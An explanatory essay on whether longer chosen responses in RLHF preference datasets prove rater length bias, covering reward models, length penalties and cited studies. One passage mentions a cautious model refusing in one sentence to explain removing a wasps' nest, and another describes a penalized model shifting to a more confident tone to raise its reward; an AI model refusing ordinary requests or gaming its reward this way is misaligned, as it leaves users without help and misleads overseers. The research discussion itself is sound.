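# Why longer chosen responses in preference datasets do not prove that raters are biased towards length

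## What a preference dataset records and how length enters it

Each entry in a preference dataset is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt (a question or an instruction), two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The label often comes from a rater, a person who has read both responses and picked one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use preference pairs to teach a model which answers people prefer.

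In many of these datasets, the chosen response tends to be longer than the rejected one. Researchers often take this as proof that raters mistake length for quality. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues observe in *A Long Way To Go* (2023) that training on preference data for helpfulness keeps making language models more long-winded, so a developer who wants shorter answers would like to know whether the raters are at fault.

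### From a prompt to a label

Every pair begins with a prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its prompts from two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) got them from a French government website where members of the public type in whatever they like. Suppose a visitor to such a site asks how to get limescale out of a kettle.

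A generator, usually a language model, then writes each response. The two responses usually come from different models. Wang and colleagues drew on 17 models, and the French site offered 104 by February 2026. A language model picks each word partly at random, so even a single model often gives answers of different lengths to the same prompt.

One model might answer the kettle question in two sentences: "Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts white vinegar and water, boil it and leave it for an hour. Then empty it and rinse it well." Another might write six: "Limescale is a common problem in areas with hard water. Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts white vinegar and water, boil it and leave it for an hour. Then empty it and rinse it well. Boil a kettle of plain water and throw it away, or your next tea will taste of vinegar. If any scale remains, repeat the treatment. A clean kettle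 also looks better on the worktop." The first answer has 26 words and the second has 70. The longer answer includes all of the shorter one, plus a useful warning about the taste, a fairly obvious remark about repeating the treatment, and two sentences of padding.

People can also write the responses in a preference dataset. In the dataset behind *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert wrote the chosen response in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs, so the labels "chosen" and "rejected" largely match whether an expert or a model wrote the response.

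On the French site, the visitor who asked the question also votes, and learns only afterwards which models wrote the answers. Wang and colleagues instead had three to five recruited raters judge each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, and justify the judgment in a sentence or two. The raters could also declare that neither response was valid. Some labels involve no rater. One of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied counts upvotes on a question-and-answer site, and another gets its rejected responses by methods such as telling a model to be unhelpful, which makes the label automatic.

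Wang and colleagues filter the judgments before releasing the dataset. Say five raters judge the kettle pair on the six-step scale, with positive numbers in favour of the longer answer, and return +1, +1, +1, +2 and −1. Wang and colleagues keep the three judgments that agree best with one another, here the three +1s, then average them and round to a whole number. They discard a pair if any rater declares both answers invalid, or if the three remaining judgments lie more than two steps apart. The kettle pair enters the dataset with the longer answer marked as slightly better, and the label does not reflect the judgment of the rater who preferred the shorter one. Where the average rounds to zero, they publish the pair as a tie but do not train on it.

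Other publishers filter on other grounds. Termignon and colleagues drop every conversation in which an automatic check detects personal data, about 5% of the total. For Arena Webdev Preferences, a set of votes on competing websites, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) removed ties, pairs whose outputs differed by less than 5% of their characters, and votes from users who had spent less than a minute or more than ten minutes on the websites. Any figure about length computed from the released pairs therefore describes only the pairs that passed the filters.

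### What the pairs are for

Developers use the finished pairs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them, then adjust the language model until its answers earn high scores from the reward model. Other methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skip the later steps and train the language model directly on the pairs (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026).

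A reward model gives each response a numerical score. Developers relate these scores to raters' choices using a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, under which the probability that a rater chooses response A over response B is a logistic function of A's score minus B's score.

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable, by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) over all pairs. If the reward model starts by scoring the long kettle answer 0.4 and the short one 0, the rule gives the long answer a 60% chance of being chosen, and a label in its favour pushes the two scores further apart.

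This calculation does not include the reasons for the choices. Suppose a reward model can detect only which response is longer. If the longer response was chosen in 60% of the pairs, the sum is smallest when the model scores every longer response ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, above the shorter one, because that lead reproduces the 60%. The lead is the same whether the raters were careless, the longer responses were better, or the pairs were assembled lopsidedly.

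### Two measures of the length difference

The chosen-longer rate is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is the longer one. Singhal and colleagues calculated it for three datasets as the accuracy of always picking the longer response. It was 55.7% for human labels, 59.6% for labels from upvotes, and 63.1% for automatic labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chosen response was shorter in 40.3% of 155,577 pairs from Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. The chosen-longer rate there is at most 59.7%, because the total includes pairs of equal length. Counting words instead of characters changes the 40.3% to 40.1%. All of these rates are above the 50% expected if length and choice were unrelated, though none is very far above it.

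The mean length gap is the average length of the chosen responses minus the average length of the rejected ones. In the pairs that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of 16 characters, or roughly three words.

It is tempting to treat the two measures as interchangeable. Here are five invented pairs, the first of them the kettle pair, with lengths in words:

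| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 26 | +44 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | +20 |
| 3 | 90 | 75 | +15 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| 5 | 80 | 400 | −320 |

The chosen response is longer in four of the five pairs, a chosen-longer rate of 80%. The chosen responses average 84 words and the rejected ones 130.2, so the mean length gap is −46.2 words. A reader who saw only the rate would conclude that longer responses win, but the mean gap alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. The mean gap is negative because the rejected response in the fifth pair is much longer than the chosen one. Such responses do occur. In the dataset that *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) presents, rejected responses are longer on average than chosen ones, and the authors suspect that the small, weak models that wrote them sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

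The share of prompts where the longest response wins should also be compared with chance. *PIKA* (2025) reports on 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each, where a reward model acted as an AI rater and made the choice. Chosen responses were 7.5% longer on average, and the longest candidate won for only 30.8% of prompts, which *PIKA* cites as one sign that length is not the dominant factor. But a rater that ignored length would pick the longest of five candidates about 20% of the time. The longest candidate therefore won about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, a difference that may be modest but is not negligible.

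### Four claims about length

Both measures describe a dataset, but people who quote them tend to draw conclusions about raters. It helps to keep four claims separate, because each needs different evidence.

The most modest is that chosen responses are longer. This is a correlation, and counting words is enough to establish it.

Saying that raters respond to length is a stronger claim than saying that length and choice are correlated. It means there is a length effect, where changing only the length of a response changes how often raters choose it. To test for this with the kettle pair, one could cut the two sentences of padding, show new raters the remaining 51 words alongside the 26-word answer, and see whether the longer answer loses support. Cutting the warning about the taste would be a poor test because it would also remove useful content. A correlation can exist without a length effect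 if a confounder influences both length and choice. For example, a stronger generator may write longer responses and also get more facts right.

Another claim is that raters have a length bias, meaning that they respond to length more than quality warrants. This claim makes sense only against a standard of quality that does not come from the same rater. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of programs that score machine translations, defines length bias as a preference for certain lengths "irrespective of true quality" and takes the true quality from human assessments made under separate guidelines. The programs mostly gave longer translations lower scores, so a length bias can favour shorter text as well as longer text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models and school mathematics, requiring only that length make no difference to the score when the correctness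 of the answer stays fixed. By this standard, a rater can choose the longer response nine times in ten without bias, provided the longer response is better that often. Agreement among raters cannot replace the outside standard, since a whole panel may share the same bias towards long answers.

The last claim is that length causes rater mistakes, meaning that in particular pairs a rater picked the worse response because of its length. A biased rater may not do this often. If the longer response is nearly always better, a rater who favors long responses will nearly always be right, and the bias will cause mistakes only in the few pairs where the shorter response is better. Length can also cause mistakes in a rater who doesn't favor long responses, for instance when the rater misses an error in the middle of a long response, or gets tired of reading and picks the short one.

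Raters can prefer a longer or shorter answer without making an error. Lambert gives two answers to a question about sleeping better, one a single sentence and the other a structured plan with headings and lists. Someone who wants a plan to follow for a month and someone who wants a tip before bed could reasonably disagree about which is better. A considered preference of this kind is a length taste, and Singhal and colleagues allow for it when they write that raters "may legitimately prefer longer and more informative outputs".

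A recorded choice does not always express an existing taste, however. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled view and form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and the choices they reversed were probably not well considered.

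Some papers treat the greater length of chosen responses as evidence that raters are biased towards length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that winning responses are systematically longer than losing ones and says this indicates a "verbosity bias". The study does have an outside standard, a clinical rubric, but the length difference alone does not establish a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) observes that longer responses are over-represented among chosen ones and states that length systematically confounds human judgments. In support, it cites another correlation and a finding that human preference gains shrink after a control for length, which is the right sort of evidence. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, also describe a bias towards longer responses, among AI raters, but they warn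 against simply attributing the preference to length, which they call a surface factor of quality.

Similar average lengths do not rule out a bias towards length either, because raters who favour length may still choose shorter responses when those are better. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) reports averages of 102.9 words for chosen responses and 104.6 for rejected ones, and concludes from this that quality, not length, mainly determined the labels. Driss and colleagues are more careful with their 40.3%, and state that their count does not identify whether length caused the choices.

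If the correlation between length and being chosen is real, it has three possible explanations. Raters may choose longer responses more often than the responses' quality warrants. Longer responses may be better more often than shorter ones, so that an accurate rater would also choose them more often. Or people and programs may have assembled the pairs so that the response more likely to be chosen was usually the longer one.

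## The case that raters are biased towards length

Researchers who believe that raters pick longer responses more often than quality warrants cite more than how often the chosen response is longer in any single dataset. They point out that very different raters tend to pick longer responses, that reward models give longer answers higher scores, that training on human choices makes language models wordier, and that removing the effect of length from the scores can improve the results.

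### Very different raters lean the same way

Longer responses also tend to win among anonymous visitors to Arena and in the human labels that Singhal and colleagues took from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser. A quirk of one website is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, looked for length bias in ten Indian languages. They worked with Karya, a data company that employs many people from rural and marginalised communities. Native speakers compared pairs of answers on a smartphone and recorded a spoken reason for each choice. Three raters judged each of 21,690 comparisons, and the majority verdict counted. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons. For a tenth of the pairs, the researchers repeated the comparison with the answers in reverse order. Both the human raters and GPT-4 gave the same verdict more than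 90% of the time, so they were not choosing at random.

Watts and colleagues then grouped the comparisons by difference in length and calculated how often the longer answer won. For GPT-4, this win fraction stayed at about 0.6 when the difference was between 40 and 100 words. People favoured the longer answer slightly more than GPT-4 did. For both, the win fraction rose with the difference at first, then fell once the difference passed 100 words.

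This is good evidence that the correlation is real. The preference for longer answers also grows with the length difference, as one would expect if length itself swayed the raters. But extra words usually bring extra content, so accurate raters could produce the same trend. When Watts and colleagues read some of the comparisons, they found that people tended to favour answers with good formatting, colloquial language and examples. Examples make an answer longer, but they may also make it better.

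The comparisons also regularly paired models near the top of the ranking, such as GPT-4o, with models near the bottom, such as Llama-2 7B, because every model was compared with every other model on 20 prompts in each language. The stronger models may have written more. Watts and colleagues do not adjust for which model wrote each response, so their 0.6 may partly reflect differences in model quality. Finding the same pattern in many datasets makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a confounder that all the datasets share.

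The fall beyond 100 words is harder to interpret. Watts and colleagues limited answers to 300 words and suspect that the very long ones contained gibberish, since many of the models handled the languages poorly. If so, raters penalised extra words that were obviously worthless, but they might still have overrated padding that read well.

### Reward models give longer answers higher scores

Reward model scores offer an indirect view of what the raters favoured. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same questions without special instructions, with a request to be brief and keep to the most crucial points, and with a request to cover every relevant aspect thoroughly. Ten widely used reward models then scored the answers. The average score was 1.156 for the concise answers, 3.231 for the original ones and 4.090 for the detailed ones. The reward models use different scales, so the models with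 the widest range influence the averages most, but each of the ten gave the detailed answers its highest score and the concise answers its lowest.

Hu and colleagues also showed pairs of answers to 25 people with expertise in language models. These raters chose the detailed answer over the original 61.6% of the time, and the concise answer over the original only 10.8% of the time. The reward models' preferences were similar. On average, they scored the original answers 2.075 above the concise ones and the detailed answers 0.859 above the original ones. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, these leads correspond to choosing the original over the concise answer 89% of the time and the detailed over the original 70% of the time, compared with 89% and 62% for the human raters. The comparison is rough because the leads are averages across different scales, but the reward models do seem to have picked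 up a preference that people have.

It is less clear what people preferred, because the three kinds of answer differ in content as well as length. Asking GPT-4 to keep to the most crucial points means asking it to leave things out. Hu and colleagues also added length without information by tripling GPT-4's answer. GPT-4, acting as the AI rater, chose the tripled answer less than half the time. They suggest that reward models' length bias begins with raters' preference for detail, which they do not attribute to length alone.

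A reward model can also rely on length more than the raters did. If raters choose longer answers because these often contain a useful extra step, a reward model that has learned only to count words will also give a high score to an answer padded with empty sentences, a mistake none of the raters made.

Singhal and colleagues found signs of this when they tracked how confidently their reward models ranked each training pair over several rounds of training. In the pairs that a model ranked confidently and correctly, the chosen response was usually the longer one. In most of the pairs that it ranked confidently but wrongly, it gave the longer response the higher score although the label favoured the shorter one. On WebGPT, where the chosen response was longer in only 55.7% of pairs, the average correlation between length and score within sets of eight generated answers was 0.72. The reward model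 therefore depended on length far more than the labels did.

Some of the ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested were trained partly on data that did not come from human raters. One was trained on more than 2.4 million pairs, some with human labels and some produced by AI, and two others were trained partly on synthetic pairs. These models' scores cannot show what raters favoured unless the effect of the human ratings can be separated from that of the other data.

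### Training on human choices makes models wordier

If raters reward length, a language model trained on their choices should produce longer answers. Singhal and colleagues tested this in 2023 by running RLHF on three datasets, WebGPT (human labels), Stack (upvotes) and RLCD (automatic labels). The model's answers grew longer on all three.

They then measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They sorted the answers by length into groups spanning 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the one dataset with human labels, only 2% of the improvement remained, so nearly all of it came from a shift towards longer answers. On RLCD 27% remained, and on Stack 53%.

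Their most striking experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards an answer for being close to a target length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/N − 1|

Singhal and colleagues set the target length, N, at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly N tokens earns a reward of 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5, whatever it contains. They compared the models trained on this reward with the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset. For another comparison, they took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

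| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, starting model (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean length after training on the length formula | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Mean length, longest of eight answers | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Wins against starting model: reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against starting model: length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
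| Wins against starting model: longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Models trained on a formula that ignores meaning did about as well against the starting model as models trained on human or automatic labels. Among the training results, this is the strongest support for the idea that preference labels mostly reward length.

The last row of the table complicates that reading. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest answers averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while the trained model's averaged 98 and won 64%. If the judges had simply rewarded length, the longer answers should have won more often. Training towards a target length seems to have improved the answers in some other way too. The judges were a panel of 12 simulated annotators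 built on OpenAI's models, which earlier work had found to agree well with human choices. Singhal and colleagues say that the experiment does not necessarily reveal flaws in the preference judgments.

The training method can add length by itself as well. Reinforcement learning of this kind balances the reward against a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the mathematical solution to this trade-off. The trained model should produce each response with a probability proportional to

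(starting probability) × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the short kettle answer and the long one, and that the reward model has learned only to favour the longer. A chosen-longer rate of 55.7% gives the longer answer a lead of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. Singhal and colleagues normally used a β of 0.04, and e^(0.23/0.04) is about 300, so the ideal trained model would give the long answer about 300 times as often as the short one. With a β of 0.12 the ratio would be about 7. A real training run stops short of this ideal, and real reward models detect more than length, but the calculation shows how a mild lean in the labels can become near-certainty in the trained model.

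Singhal and colleagues used the same WebGPT labels and the same reward model at two values of β. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 when β was 0.04, but only to 120 when β was 0.12. The raters' labels were the same in both runs, so the growth in length cannot measure how biased those labels were.

Answers can also grow longer without any preference labels. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that models also learn to write more than they need to when they are trained with a program that checks whether their final answers are correct, because a longer chain of reasoning slightly raises the chance of a correct solution. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard method averaged 12,885 tokens and scored 41.0, while a version that reduced the reward for longer responses averaged 8,760 tokens and scored 44.0.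 These counts include the model's reasoning, so they are not directly comparable with the length of a chat answer. Li and colleagues do, however, blame biased reward models for the growth in length when the reward comes from human preferences.

Length does not explain all of the gain from training, either. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after training with DPO, which lengthened the answers by about 80 words or tokens on average. GPT-4 compared the answers with a reference answer. When the reference had its usual fixed length, DPO raised win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. When the reference was in the same length range as the model's answer, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. By this measure, length accounts for some of the improvement, but about two thirds to five sixths of it remained.

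### Removing length from the scores

Another test of the idea is to remove the influence of length from the reward model and see whether the results improve. Length calibration does this after training. It estimates how quickly the score rises with length across many responses, then subtracts the part of each response's score that its length predicts. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 for each extra word, and the reward model gives the 70-word kettle answer 0.4 and the 26-word answer 0. Calibration subtracts 0.70 from the first and 0.26 from the second, leaving −0.30 and −0.26, so the short answer now scores higher.

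Other studies change how the reward model is trained. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a large reward model together with a much smaller one. They added random noise to the smaller model's input to obscure the meaning of the text, so that it would learn crude cues such as length, and then discarded it. They report better language model performance irrespective of length. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the chosen response was the longer one about as often as the shorter one. On Stack, a model trained on the balanced data wrote answers of 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and the simulated annotators preferred its answers to those of the model trained in the standard way 57% of the time. If removing the link between length and preference makes answers both shorter and better,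 the original labels may well have overvalued length.

However, another remedy besides the balanced data also worked on Stack. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer an answer to the right question over an answer to a different question. The resulting language model's answers averaged 256 tokens, almost as many as before, and won 58% of comparisons. So an improvement after a correction for length does not have to come from shorter answers.

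A more basic problem is that these methods assume the point in dispute. Length calibration subtracts the same amount for every word of the kettle answer, whether the word is part of the useful warning about the taste of vinegar or the remark about the worktop. This is justified only if quality does not depend on length. Similarly, the smaller model in Shen and colleagues' method picks up whatever is easy to learn, which may include things that raters had good reason to value.

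Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested the assumption on WebGPT's human labels. They compared an ordinary reward model with two corrected for length, one trained on length-balanced data and the other, ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the reward model. They also included their own model, which uses the prompt to set how much length should count. They divided the pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" ones, according to how the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses compared.

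| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The ordinary reward model did worse than chance on the length-neutral pairs. The two uniform corrections fixed much of this, but they more than doubled the errors on the length-sensitive pairs and lowered overall accuracy. Bu and colleagues conclude that length legitimately matters in some judgments. For example, someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old may want a fuller answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy.

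Their conclusion is plausible, but the figures do not prove it. Accuracy here means agreement with the raters' choices, so if the raters were biased towards length, even a perfect correction would lower it. The small gain from weighting length by prompt is just as ambiguous. The reward model may have learned which questions deserve longer answers, or on which questions raters overvalue longer answers.

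Correcting one bias can also create another problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment that trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, with a reward equal to the usual score minus λ points for every 100 tokens, so a 200-token response lost 16 points when λ was 8. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions. Its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. When λ was 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift, not the training itself.

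*Reward Bias Substitution* explains that a reward model responds to several features that tend to occur together. When length is penalized, the language model can still raise its score through another feature, such as a confident tone. The paper proves that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that goes too far or moves the bias to another feature, even if the testers know the real quality of every response. They also need to examine the responses that the language model writes after training with the corrected reward. The paper surveys 30 published corrections and finds that none has enough reported evidence to show that it succeeded. An improved benchmark score after length calibration is therefore weak evidence that rewarding length was an error, and even weaker evidence that raters introduced the error.

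### Where the claim about constant content comes from

A test in which people chose between longer and shorter versions of the same content would avoid many of these difficulties. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) write that recent studies have demonstrated that both models and human annotators often prefer longer responses "even when content is held constant". They cite two studies for this claim, but neither tested people in this way.

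In the first experiment of *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wachi and colleagues, 2023), a single language model wrote 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, and GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers. GPT-4 usually preferred the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. No people judged these pairs, and the answers differed in content as well as length. Saito and colleagues say that this result does not show a bias, since the longer answers may have been better.

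Their second experiment compared AI judgments with existing human choices. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to judge pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people also tended to choose the longer response. The AI raters usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer response, but often picked the longer one even when people had chosen the shorter. Saito and colleagues measure verbosity bias as the AI rater's error rate when people chose the shorter response, minus its error rate when people chose the longer. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.328 and GPT-3.5 had 0.428. A rater would have GPT-4's bias if, for example, it disagreed with people on 52.8% of the pairs where they chose the shorter response and 20% of the pairs where they chose the longer.

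The measure treats the human choices as correct, so it cannot reveal a bias in the people who made them. Earlier studies had lengthened texts while keeping the content the same. Saito and colleagues say they used human choices instead to cover a wider range of questions. The earlier studies they describe tested AI raters. In one, researchers padded lists by repeating items, which fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90% of the time and GPT-4 less than 10%.

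The other citation is to Shen and colleagues, who trained a reward model on the HH data and had it score 4,000 responses from a language model. Longer responses tended to receive higher scores. Raters made the choices in the training data, but nobody compared the 4,000 responses, and the study did not hold their content constant. Shen and colleagues mention raters' liking for longer text only as a possible reason why length and the other features of a response might be linked.

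Neither study can support the sentence because, as Kim and colleagues themselves point out, content and length tend to vary together in natural responses, so comparing those responses cannot isolate the effect of length. They therefore generate rewritten versions of responses to train their reward model.

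## The case that longer responses are often better

Content and length vary together in natural responses because a good answer usually takes some words to write, while many bad answers are short. On many kinds of prompt, an accurate rater who ignored length would therefore choose the longer response more than half the time.

### Where the extra words go

Longer responses often cover more of the question. If a user asks what to check before buying a used car, a short response might cover the tyres and the mileage, while a longer one might add the service history and any unpaid loan on the car. A longer response can also show the working. If a jacket costs £60 after a 25% discount, its old price was £80, and a response that adds "£60 is 75% of the old price, and 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80" lets the reader check the figure. Extra length can also be needed to handle an exception. For example, a program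 that calculates the average value of a day's orders needs an extra line for days without orders, or it will divide by zero and crash.

Other responses are short because the model failed to complete the task. A model that hits its length limit may stop at step four of a seven-step recipe. A cautious model may give a one-sentence refusal when asked how to remove a wasps' nest. Another may translate only two paragraphs of a five-paragraph letter. A complete response to any of these prompts will almost certainly be longer, and a careful rater will choose it.

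For some prompts, a shorter response is better. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave the raters of Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* dataset the example of a prompt that quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" earns 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" earns 3, although both get full marks for correctness.

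Rating rules can also favour fuller answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters compared the two HelpSteer2 responses to each prompt, prioritising instruction following, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. An incomplete answer counted as less correct, while unnecessary verbosity counted against a response only under clarity. A rater who followed the rules would therefore choose a wordy but complete answer over a concise one that left out something important. When two responses tied on everything else, raters were to choose the shorter.

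In one of the guidelines' worked examples, about photosynthesis, the better response is more than twice as long as the other, and it is better partly because it gives additional facts. In another, about ways to increase oxygen, the longer response is worse because it labels its list with capital letters when the prompt required lower-case ones, and because it gets respiration wrong. A rater who learned from these examples would often choose longer responses, but for reasons other than their length.

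### Information and length in GPT-4's answers

Hu and colleagues split the quality of a response into "information mass", the amount of information it contains, which grows with length, and "desirability", which covers traits such as correctness and consistency that do not depend on length. They used concise, original and detailed answers that GPT-4 wrote to 805 prompts, intending to vary information mass while keeping desirability constant.

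With GPT-4 as the AI rater, the detailed answers beat the original ones 65.8% of the time and the concise answers beat them 16.0% of the time. Information mass, which Hu and colleagues estimate using conditional entropy, was also lowest for the concise answers and highest for the detailed ones. GPT-4 was not simply favoring longer answers. Answers it had been told to fill with trivia and tangents, which added words but not information, lost to the originals more often than they won, as the tripled answers had.

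They also asked GPT-4 for answers of particular lengths and compared these with its original answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested length (words) | Mean length (words) | Mean information mass | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

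From the shortest group to the longest, word count grows more than sixfold but information mass grows by only about a quarter. Each extra hundred words adds less information mass than the last. In the longest group, the win rate falls even though information mass is still rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

GPT-4 both wrote the answers and judged them. The experiment therefore shows how information and length vary together in one model's writing and how that model responds to them, but not how people respond. When Hu and colleagues used Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, as the rater, the results agreed with GPT-4's, but the much smaller Llama3-8B rated long, copied answers noticeably more favorably. So a rater may prefer longer natural answers for their content, or partly for their length alone.

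Hu and colleagues relied on their instructions to keep desirability equal but did not measure it. A concise answer may have lost the qualification that made it correct.

Their results with human raters hint at this. When the 25 raters compared the concise answers with reference answers from the same 200-word range, rather than with the usual reference, the concise answers won 29.6% of the time, up from 10.8%, and the detailed answers won 56.0%, down from 61.6%. Both figures moved closer to 50%, as they should if length or information mattered. But the concise answers still lost most of the time, either because they were shorter than the reference even within the same range or because they were worse in some other way.

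### Separate scores for verbosity and helpfulness

Datasets in which raters scored verbosity and helpfulness separately give better evidence about people. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the first dataset in the Nvidia series, a single model wrote up to four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, and about 200 raters scored the responses one at a time. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, always from different sources, and at least three raters scored each response. In both datasets, raters scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4.

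The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |
| Length in characters | 0.195 | 0.085 |
| *Mean length (characters)* | *497* | *1,493* |

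Longer and more verbose responses got slightly higher helpfulness scores. Based on the squared correlations, length accounts for about 4% of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer and less than 1% in HelpSteer2.

Wang and colleagues also report that in HelpSteer the other four attributes together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 0.8525², or 72.7%. Coherence, complexity and verbosity therefore add only about 0.3 percentage points together, although verbosity on its own would account for 6.5%. Nearly all of the link between verbosity and helpfulness overlaps with correctness, which the raters took to include having all the pertinent facts. Raters with no length bias would produce this pattern if they valued extra words for the facts in them.

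The link between verbosity and helpfulness is much weaker in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, and Wang and colleagues take this to mean that verbosity influenced the raters less. They may be right, but the responses were also three times as long, stronger models wrote them, the prompts were more conversational, and more people scored each response. A 500-character response may well leave out something useful, and a 1,500-character response has more room for padding, so the true link between length and quality could have weakened too.

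Weak correlations like these are enough to produce chosen-longer rates of the size seen in preference datasets. Suppose two responses come at random from a large collection in which length and helpfulness both follow a bell curve and have correlation r. The longer one is then also the more helpful one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.195, this gives 56%, and for r = 0.085 it gives 53%. The conversion is rough because real lengths do not follow a bell curve and real pairs share a prompt. Still, 56% is about how often Singhal and colleagues found that WebGPT's human labelers preferred the longer response, and it corresponds to a correlation so weak that length is nearly useless for predicting how helpful any one response is.

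In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters explained their choices in writing. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the explanations and found that 63.7% referred to how informative a response was and 19.7% to how concise it was. The raters evidently noticed when a response was too long, though people's written reasons for a choice may differ from their actual ones.

Wang and colleagues told raters to judge verbosity relative to what the prompt called for, and to give an especially long response a high score whether its length came from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". A correlation between verbosity and helpfulness therefore combines the effects of padding and useful detail. If raters penalised padding and rewarded detail, the two effects could partly cancel out, making the correlation small even if raters cared a lot about whether the extra length was useful.

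### What people change when they improve an answer

Another way to find out whether better answers are longer is to have people improve some answers and count the characters. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback on model responses and had a separate group of people use it to edit the responses. They excluded responses that most raters had found perfectly helpful or not helpful at all, which left 14,461 to edit.

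The edited answers to coding prompts were 782 characters longer on average, an increase of about 35%. Wang and colleagues think the editors added comments, explanations and code for cases the original had missed, such as running on Windows as well as Unix. Answers to general prompts grew by only 34 characters, or 2%. Answers in science and mathematics shrank by 28 characters, and answers in languages other than English by 91.

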